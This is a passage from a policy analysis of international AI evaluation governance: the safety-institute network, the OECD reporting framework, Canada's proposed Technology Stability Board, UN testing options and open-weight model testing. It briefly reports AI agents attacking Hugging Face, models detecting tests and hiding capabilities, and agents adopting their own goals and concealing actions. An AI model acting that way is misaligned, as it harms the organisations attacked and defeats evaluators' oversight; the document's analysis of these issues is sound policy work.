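UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and look for faults in the results. They should also state how uncertain the results are, consider other languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Much of this follows from what went wrong in the joint tests. The members left open what information evaluators should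 share or withhold.

A longer best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. It is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software mark the answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark that is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data, how to bring out a model's full ability, and how to check an automated grader against human judgement.

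The guide leaves out most of the work needed to establish that a model has a dangerous capability. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps its user, or the interpretation of results. AISI's Zero Energy test would fall outside it, although the guide notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The first guide came seven months after the San Diego meeting, and in that time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

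*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute and published by the Canadian innovation department (ISED), recommends openness about methods and "selective disclosure" of details that could enable misuse. UK AISI's summary gives hacking datasets and ways round safeguards as examples of what to withhold. This is sensible advice for a public report, but a network that wanted to circulate the withheld material among governments would also need rules about who may receive it and how recipients may use it.

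### Why the network shares methods and not dangerous findings

The network's publicly known work is exchanging methods. Its members may share more in private, but the events of 2026 suggest that membership helps them little when a dangerous model appears. The EU still waited a long time for Mythos, and membership did not protect Britain's access in September.

Developers' terms are probably the main obstacle. AISI would risk losing its access to unreleased models if it passed the results to nine other members, which is partly why Thurnherr would withhold the results until the models are released.

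Governments have a similar rule for their own secrets. Under originator control, whoever supplies confidential information decides who else may see it. If a British finding drew on both a developer's unreleased model and advice from the intelligence services, AISI would need permission from both before sharing the details with Japan or Kenya. The supplier has to approve only one recipient in a two-way exchange but nine in the network, and having doubts about one of them may be enough to stop the exchange.

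The members also differ greatly in what they can do. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking scheme. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's reviewers were well placed to spot errors, though they did not control the system. Income does not fully explain this division of work, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

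Unequal testing capacity makes a joint test of a frontier model harder to organise, but it does not explain why members do not share findings, because a government can use a warning about a model without being able to test it. Members such as Japan, France and Australia have run their own tests, but nothing published shows that they have access to other members' confidential results.

American priorities matter more than any other member's because most of the leading developers are American. In February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States still contributes to the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the July guide builds on a NIST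 draft. But the United States has more reason to support common standards, which can help American companies sell their models abroad, than to share dangerous findings, which could give away a security advantage.

China is not a member of the network, which removes one common objection to sharing results, that a rival government would see them. Keeping China out may be necessary for members to exchange dangerous findings, but they still have no visible system for doing so, even though most of them are American allies.

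Smaller groups within the network may achieve more. After the July 2025 exercise, Singapore and South Korea ran their own study of how agents leak data during routine office tasks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Two institutes with similar interests could choose the subject and run the tests without waiting for the other eight, although the subject was not especially secret.

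The members could start by using their contracts with developers to arrange how dangerous findings are shared. Before testing begins, an institute could ask the developer for permission to tell named partners that a capability exists and roughly how strong it is, while keeping the exploit or protocol to itself. The partners would get a warning they could act on, and the developer would know in advance who would receive it. The US government would probably want to approve the list of partners for an American model.

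## The OECD, the G7 and Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

The governments behind most of the network's institutes also meet in two older groups. The G7 consists of seven large democracies and the EU, and the OECD is a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. China belongs to neither. At the G7's request, the OECD collects companies' own accounts of how they manage AI risk. Since September 2026, Canada has been promoting a new international body, the Technology Stability Board, that would evaluate models before their release.

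### What companies tell the OECD

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the resulting questionnaire is based on the code's 11 actions and opened to companies in February 2025.

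The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, in what appears to be its original wording, requires a company to explain how it classifies risks and how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development. The company also has to say whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. Other sections cover information security, labels for AI-generated content and safety research. The OECD estimated that all seven sections would take three to four hours to complete. The questions are about practices, so a company can describe how it tests for hacking ability without reporting what any of its models scored.

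On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version 2.0 of the framework in Paris. It separates the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that build on or use them, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) said the changes would extend the framework beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized businesses.

By 30 November the OECD had listed 35 reports published in 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. But most of the other participants, such as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea, do not train frontier models. No Chinese company appears on the list, and neither do Meta or xAI. In May the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon and the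 French developer Mistral AI. By the end of November Mistral had published no report, and Amazon had published only its 2025 report.

### What nobody checks

The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports beforehand, and companies must leave out anything confidential. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* did give its staff clerical checks to make, which were to confirm that the company was based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it had answered every question and that its links worked.

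Under the same rules, the OECD could remove a company from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not check reports itself, so it would have to learn of the problem from someone else, such as an outside evaluator or a journalist. The penalty would be losing a listing on a web page, whereas a developer that misleads the EU's AI Office risks a fine.

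The pilot rules also let the OECD request "additional non-public supporting information". This is the closest the framework comes to a confidential channel, but the rules did not specify who would read the information or how the OECD would protect it. The framework gives the OECD no role in testing models, and the organisation is not known to have staff who test them.

The reports still have some value because a government can compare a company's promises from one year to the next, and an outside evaluator can compare those promises with what the company did. It is harder to compare companies with each other. The OECD analysed 20 submissions from the first round and found that companies differed both in the risks that concerned them and in how they identified and evaluated risk. Companies need to report only once a year, so a government could not rely on the framework for news of a particular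 model.

### AI incidents

The OECD has also spent several years trying to get governments to describe AI incidents in the same way. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) noted that the OECD had convened an expert group to develop a framework for reporting incidents. The OECD has since published definitions and a common reporting format, and it runs a public monitor that gathers cases from the news. The work continued with an expert workshop in November 2025, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

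Common definitions matter more now that incidents cross borders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, officials in several countries had reason to ask whether anything similar had happened elsewhere, and they could answer only if everyone counted the same events. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, but ideally a dangerous capability is found before it leads to any. Such a finding might fit the OECD's separate category of "hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm. A monitor that relies on news reports would still miss the finding until somebody made it public.

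### Canada's proposal

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in mid-September 2026 that a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. The FSB coordinates the authorities that oversee the world's banks and markets. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018, while he was governor of the Bank of Canada and then of the Bank of England.

Before Carney's remarks, Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", also modelled on the FSB, to protect geopolitical stability from rapid change driven by AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, used to be publisher of the firm's media company, so he may well have known of the proposal, but that does not show that Canada's plan came from it.

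Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and proposed the Technology Stability Board to G7 counterparts on 22 September. The board would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) added that it would check whether a model was fit for its purpose. The G7 had not agreed to create any such body, despite what the two headlines might suggest.

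G7 leaders had already discussed access to American models in mid-June, while the American directive was keeping foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They considered a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Britain is a G7 member, but any agreement they reached did not prevent the White House request that interrupted AISI's access in September. News of that request broke two days after Solomon's talks. A board with several foreign members would ask for more than AISI had just been refused.

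Solomon was still arguing for the board on 3 December, when he told journalists at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada does not appear to have published a list of members, a budget, or an explanation of how the board would obtain models.

### Who supports it

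Support so far is mostly for international cooperation in general. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said Brussels is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Brussels hopes President Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Uuk. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw working with Congress as an opportunity but said it would take time. The open letter that asked EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully also asked them specifically to back Canada's board. The EU does not seem to have done so.

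The American government is the main obstacle. In February Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States also rejected international controls on AI at the UN Security Council in September, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Most of the models a board would want to evaluate are American, so the board could do little without Washington's consent.

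It is unclear whether China would join, or whether Canada would want it to. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reported that Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, around the time of a Shenzhen summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. According to the Canadian account of the meeting, the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance but named no body and set no timetable. China also has its own plan. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat called in June for a global AI cooperation organisation.

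At the summit Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" and suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. China and the United States could do both without showing each other an unreleased model. Solomon's proposal for testing before release would be much harder to extend to China, whose developers compete with American ones. Canada may have to choose between a board that includes China and one that gets early access to American models.

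### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. A decade later, during the global financial crisis, the G20 turned it into the FSB and brought in China, India, Brazil and other large economies. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It is a broad club that other states cannot simply join.

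The FSB's members decide by consensus. Its charter is not a treaty and expressly creates no legal obligations. Members promise to adopt the standards they agree on, but each has to do so through its own laws and regulators. For example, the FSB names the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy every year, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital.

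Peer review puts some pressure on members to keep their promises. Officials from other countries examine how a member has applied a standard, and the FSB publishes their report. The report embarrasses a country that has fallen behind, and its banks may face more suspicion abroad.

Financial authorities share sensitive information in smaller groups. The FSB and the IMF privately brief ministers and central bank governors on severe risks to the financial system. The home country authorities of each of the largest banks run a crisis management group with authorities from the other main countries where the bank does business. Supervisors from several countries also pool data at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel on the largest banks' exposures, under an agreement that restricts who may see the data.

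| | Financial Stability Board | Canada's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Authorities from 24 jurisdictions and the EU, including the United States and China | No list; talks with G7 and G20 countries |
| Decisions | By consensus | No rule announced |
| Examination of companies | Left to national supervisors | Evaluation of models before release |
| Confidential information | Exchanged mainly among the authorities concerned | No arrangements announced |
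| Peer review | Of members' laws and supervision | Not mentioned |

The proposal takes its name and general purpose from the FSB, but the FSB does not do the one job that Solomon has described. It does not inspect banks before they open or approve their products. A body modelled more closely on the FSB would leave model testing to CAISI, AISI and the AI Office, and would help them agree on standards and warn one another.

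### Bank supervisors and AI institutes

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can manage without legal powers of its own because its members have them. A bank needs a licence, must report detailed data to its supervisor and has to let inspectors in. If the supervisors agree at the FSB that banks should hold more capital, they can require it in their own countries.

Most AI institutes could not do the equivalent, because they depend on developers' consent. If they agreed on a standard, most could only ask companies to follow it.

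In October, Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, was considering new minimum standards for banks because of the risks from frontier models and AI agents (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*). OSFI can impose such standards on a bank that uses Claude, but not on Claude's developer, Anthropic. Canada's AI safety institute has no recorded model runs in the network's joint tests, so Canada, which proposed the board, would probably depend on other members to test models.

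Financial authorities are also becoming interested in the models themselves. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who became the FSB's chair in 2025, told the G20 that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders". Some supervisors can already oversee technology companies. An EU law, for instance, covers suppliers on which banks critically depend. But that power exists to keep financial services running, so it would be a poor basis for investigating whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

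More governments also have something to trade in banking than in frontier AI. The largest banks are based in North America, Europe, China and Japan and need permission to run branches abroad, so most supervisors depend on one another for information. Frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China and can serve foreign customers over the internet. Britain could contribute its testing skill, and the EU has a large market and the AI Act, but most other members would mainly receive information.

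Bank supervisors also share measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risky assets. AI testers are still developing common measures, and in the network's joint tests, small differences in software changed a model's score.

Canada has a good reply to the complaint about powers. Before 2008 many countries lacked laws for closing a large bank without a public bailout. In 2011 the FSB agreed on the powers every member should have, and the EU and others then passed laws to grant them. An AI board could likewise begin with weak institutes and press governments to strengthen them. But the FSB's members already supervised the banks and had just been through a crisis that cost their taxpayers a great deal. Their reforms were also slow. The G20 asked the FSB in 2013 for a standard on how large failing banks should absorb their own losses, and banks did not have to meet it until 2019.

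The crisis management groups may be the most useful part of the Financial Stability Board model. A board could form a small group for each developer, made up of its home government and a few others with the security and expertise to use the findings. The developer would know who received them, and members outside the group could get a general warning. Peer review could check whether each institute was secure enough to join. American officials would have to lead the groups for Anthropic and OpenAI, which might make the scheme more acceptable in Washington, but those officials could also decide what the other governments saw.

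The timing is better at the G20 than at the G7, because Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, when the United States is due to take over the G7 presidency. Britain plans to make AI central to its presidency, according to EconoTimes, but its stated aim is shared principles and standards, which is much less than a board that tests models. The G20 also includes China and Russia, and it works by consensus, so the United States could block a board there as well.

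## The UN Scientific Panel and proposals for UN testing capacity

The United States could block a new AI body at the G20 by itself, but in the UN General Assembly it has only one of 193 votes. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

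The Panel assesses research on AI for every member state, but it has no laboratory and no right to see a model. Some governments and researchers want an international body that could do more. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that states need common ways to assess frontier models.

### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly set the Panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. These must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

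The resolution limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it could not run its own tests of a new model without a broader mandate. The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military matters, which the Panel has taken to exclude chemical and biological misuse involving the military. The Panel could therefore consider whether a model would help a criminal make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so, even if the same test could show both.

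The UN General Assembly's text does not entitle the Panel to unpublished data. The Panel can ask for it, but neither states nor companies have to reply. However, "existing research" need not mean published research, and the Panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could probably use confidential test results if a developer volunteered them.

The resolution has no procedure for keeping such results secret. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the Panel to write its own rules. After the February vote, Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

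Panel members have the status of UN "experts on mission", so some general UN rules apply to them. They promise not to take instructions from any government, and they may not reveal non-public information that they learn through their position unless their duties require it or the Secretary-General authorises it. A developer would probably want stronger protection, such as originator control, which would let it decide who else saw its results. The UN regulations give that power to the Secretary-General instead.

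A company would also consider who the members are. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. One of the two Chinese members founded Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Ukraine abstained in February and objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. None of this shows that anyone would leak. But sharing an unreleased model's results with the whole Panel would give them to people who work for the company's competitors, so the company would probably insist on a smaller group of readers.

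### Staff and donors

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, without whom it "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The report does not list the amounts.

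The report names 12 people in the secretariat, who handle coordination, fundraising, communications and editing, and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN who also helped. None of them has the job of testing models. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give it that role and wanted to involve more UN agencies. A new testing unit would probably start a similar contest over who runs it, since UN agencies compete for mandates as donor money shrinks.

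### What the Preliminary Report says about testing

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The full report is due in 2027.

The Panel reports that outsiders can check little, because developers largely design the tests of their own models and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Without rigorous independent assessment like that required for medicines and aircraft, the Panel says, assurance of safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill. Models may also have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect when they are being tested and could hide what they can do.

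Some methods need deeper access, such as a classifier (a small program trained to sort examples into categories) that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. The report says outsiders can assess such a tool on a closed model only if developers give trusted evaluators that access. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

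The Panel faces the same obstacle in its own work. Its account of Mythos Preview draws on Anthropic's announcement and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to the report, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The report calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures, the rise was at least 1,300%. This error does not change the conclusion, and the larger limitation is that the Panel could not run the model to check the public claims.

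The report mostly suggests national measures, such as building safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. It also describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for a continuous dialogue among developers, states and scientists, but it does not propose that the UN test models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Panel announced the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

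Two months is quick for a UN body, but the claim about training is hard for outsiders to check because the evidence is in the training records. Nothing in the Panel's announcement suggests that OpenAI gave it private records, so the brief is probably an expert interpretation of what was already known.

### The Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments discuss the Panel's findings with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 people.

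A meeting of that size cannot handle secret information and was not designed to, but it can show what most states want. The recurring themes in CADE's account are gaps in computing power and skills, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something closer to testing. According to a UN transcript, a speaker recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

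Six months earlier, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed that the first two Dialogues produce a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is a better opportunity because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments on "common understandings". Agreement will still be difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* quotes a speaker in Geneva who called finding it among 193 states "almost impossible".

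### Proposals for an international body

Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its interim report, published that December, listed functions that international governance should eventually perform, from scientific assessment to monitoring risks and holding states to agreed norms, but did not assign them to particular institutions. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended the Panel, the Dialogue and a global fund that could pay for shared computing and testing tools, mainly to help developers in countries that lack them.

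The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. It said states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Supporters of an agency can now argue that the risks met that condition in 2026. Very few companies can build a model like Mythos, and models have already attacked real organisations.

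Academic proposals go further. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. Researchers from many countries would use large amounts of computing power to study advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the Panel, is a co-author. The paper warns that developers might refuse access to their models for security or commercial reasons, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

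*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the regulation of companies to national regulators. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulation met agreed standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed to meet them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most drastic arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

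| Proposal | Who would test | On whose computers | Access to closed models | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's global fund | Users of the tools it pays for | Shared computing | Not provided | Voluntary contributions |
| AI Safety Project | The project's own researchers | The project's | By agreement with developers | Agreement among the participants |
| Certified national regulation | National regulators | Left to each country | Under national law | Certification backed by trade restrictions |
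| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium | The consortium's | Complete, because it would build the models | A ban on advanced development elsewhere |

Only the consortium could work without a developer's cooperation or a national law, because it would abolish independent frontier developers. No government with a large AI industry is likely to accept that.

Recent political appeals are vaguer. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). That deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments are far from an agreement.

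A year after that letter, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 15 other countries asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported the statement. The statement leaves open whether the institution would test models itself or check tests run by others. Either way, it would need test results to know when a model had crossed a threshold.

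At the Security Council the next day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring them and secure channels for sharing information about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In Xinhua's account, neither offered the UN a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, similarly noted that Altman and other company heads backed Amodei's earlier call to slow development but did not help work out the details.

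### What a small UN unit might cost

The known budgets of national institutes give a rough range for the cost, from about $10 million a year at CAISI to about $80 million at Britain's AISI. The estimate below is for a unit with 30 technical staff, roughly what AISI had in May 2024 and slightly fewer than the EU's evaluation unit has now. Its figures for staff, contracts and premises are assumptions. The last item is the UN's usual 13% charge for administering voluntary funds.

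| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 30 people at $250,000, including benefits | $7.5 million |
| Security, legal and office staff | 10 people at $200,000, including benefits | $2 million |
| Model use and servers | Several thousand long test runs | $3 million |
| Outside specialists | Contracts to build test networks and biology tasks | $2 million |
| Secure premises and systems | One site | $3 million |
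| UN administrative charge | 13% of the items above | $2.3 million |
| Total | | $19.8 million |

Pay affects the unit's total cost most. If the unit had to spend $400,000 on each technical expert to compete with developers, the total would rise to about $25 million. Model use has a smaller effect. A median GPT-6 Astra run cost $429 in AISI's Zero Energy test, and at that price $3 million would buy about 7,000 runs, although the unit would also need servers for open-weight models.

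The estimate is about twice CAISI's budget and a quarter of AISI's, but the money would probably buy less at the UN. CAISI and AISI can both call on specialists in their own governments' security agencies, whereas a UN unit would have to hire its own or persuade governments to lend theirs.

Twenty million dollars is about 0.6% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which the General Assembly set at roughly $3.45 billion. But that budget was about 7% smaller than the previous year's, and the UN abolished around 2,900 posts. A request for 40 new posts would be hard to defend, and the United States, which is assessed for 22% of the budget, would presumably oppose it. Donors are a more likely source. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to run such a unit for three and a half years. But few donors will want to fund testers who cannot get access to the models.

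### A UN laboratory

The case for a UN laboratory is that it could choose what to investigate and publish its findings for everyone. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on particular models, and AISI's access depends on the US government's tolerance. According to UN figures in the *Preliminary Report*, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and few of them are likely to have their own laboratory.

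Such a laboratory could begin useful work without access to any secrets. The Panel's brief on capacity-building, as summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that users can bypass some models' safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. It also finds that countries can use evaluation sets written with native speakers to check how systems perform in their own languages. In the safety institutes' joint tests, Singapore ran tasks that Kenya had written, but Kenyan researchers could run their own at a UN laboratory. Much of this work needs only released models, and the laboratory could download open-weight ones without asking permission.

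Testing an unreleased American model would be harder, because the laboratory would need the developer's agreement, probably a version without safeguards, and perhaps an American export licence. It would also have to avoid accidents like AISI's in July. Because the UN has legal immunity, anyone harmed by a UN test might be unable to sue, and might have no other remedy unless the UN had agreed to one in advance.

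### Commissioning national laboratories

The UN could instead run a small office that decides what to test and pays accredited national laboratories to do it. The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses designated laboratories in a similar way. Two laboratories in different countries would test the same model separately, and the office would compare their results before reporting to member states.

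This would use existing people and equipment. It would cost about $5 million a year, including the UN's charge, for ten staff at $250,000 each and four commissioned tests at an assumed $500,000 each. Accreditation would be valuable in itself, because a proficiency test is meant to catch errors like the software differences that lowered Singapore's score in the first joint test.

But an inspector can divide a chemical sample and send it to several laboratories, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Each laboratory would need permission to use the model, and further permission to tell the UN what it found. There are also few laboratories to choose from. If the White House again asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, as it did in September, the UN might have only an American laboratory's judgement of an American model. For now, the design would work best on models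 that are already public, or on unreleased ones whose home government wants laboratories abroad to confirm the result.

### Reviewing other people's results

The least ambitious design is a panel that reads test results from developers, national institutes and private evaluators and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A few members of the Scientific Panel could do this under a confidentiality agreement. SecureBio did something similar when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report.

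Reviewing a completed test takes only a few staff and requires no laboratory or copy of the model. It arguably fits the Panel's existing mandate, since a completed test is existing research. The Panel is also free to publish at short notice. Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the Panel's working groups should issue special reports on urgent topics, and the September brief was much like such a report.

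The reviewers would depend on what others chose to test and hand over, so they might spot a weak argument but could easily miss a dangerous ability that nobody had looked for. Readers would have to trust a judgement without seeing the evidence, which is awkward for a scientific body whose authority rests on showing its sources. An American institute would also need permission to share its results with foreigners. Even so, this is the only one of the three designs that the UN could try within a year, and it could start with one developer's cooperation.

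### American and other objections

The United States objects to the institution itself, whatever its design. In February its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In September President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The American position contains some tension, because a model that can break into defended networks is plainly a matter of international security. But the United States can answer that its own agencies already test such models and that a UN body would expose the findings to foreign readers without adding expertise.

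Other governments accept the Panel but want different things from it. In the February debate, China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue", and the main bloc of developing countries called for a fair part in governing AI. According to Oweke, when the Panel was being negotiated, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over it, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. A testing unit would reopen that argument with more at stake, because whoever supervised it could influence which country's models it tested first.

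A majority in the General Assembly could create such a unit over American objections, just as it appointed the Panel over them. The unit would then have staff and a mandate but no access to the American models that worry governments most. The next natural occasion to create it is the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel, in the session that opens in September 2027. Member states may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and could change their mandates.

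## China's evaluators and its open-weight models

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) make the strongest open-weight models, and a UN laboratory could test these models without their permission. Any forum with enough computers and skilled staff can also remove the models' refusals and repeat another body's tests. The developer cannot set conditions or see what the testers ask.

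CAISI worked this way in the summer of 2026 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers they controlled. They also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure that a mistake in their setup was not lowering the model's scores.

### The British measurement

A forum that can test only open-weight models will usually be testing models weaker than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases.

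Its first test consisted of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

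AISI also ran the models on the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on the simulated network. The model did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models of its day, so DeepSeek's gap on that test must have been more than seven months.

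The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices make testing affordable for a small forum, but they also help attackers.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI assessed four Chinese models in 2026. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall. DeepSeek had estimated the gap at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

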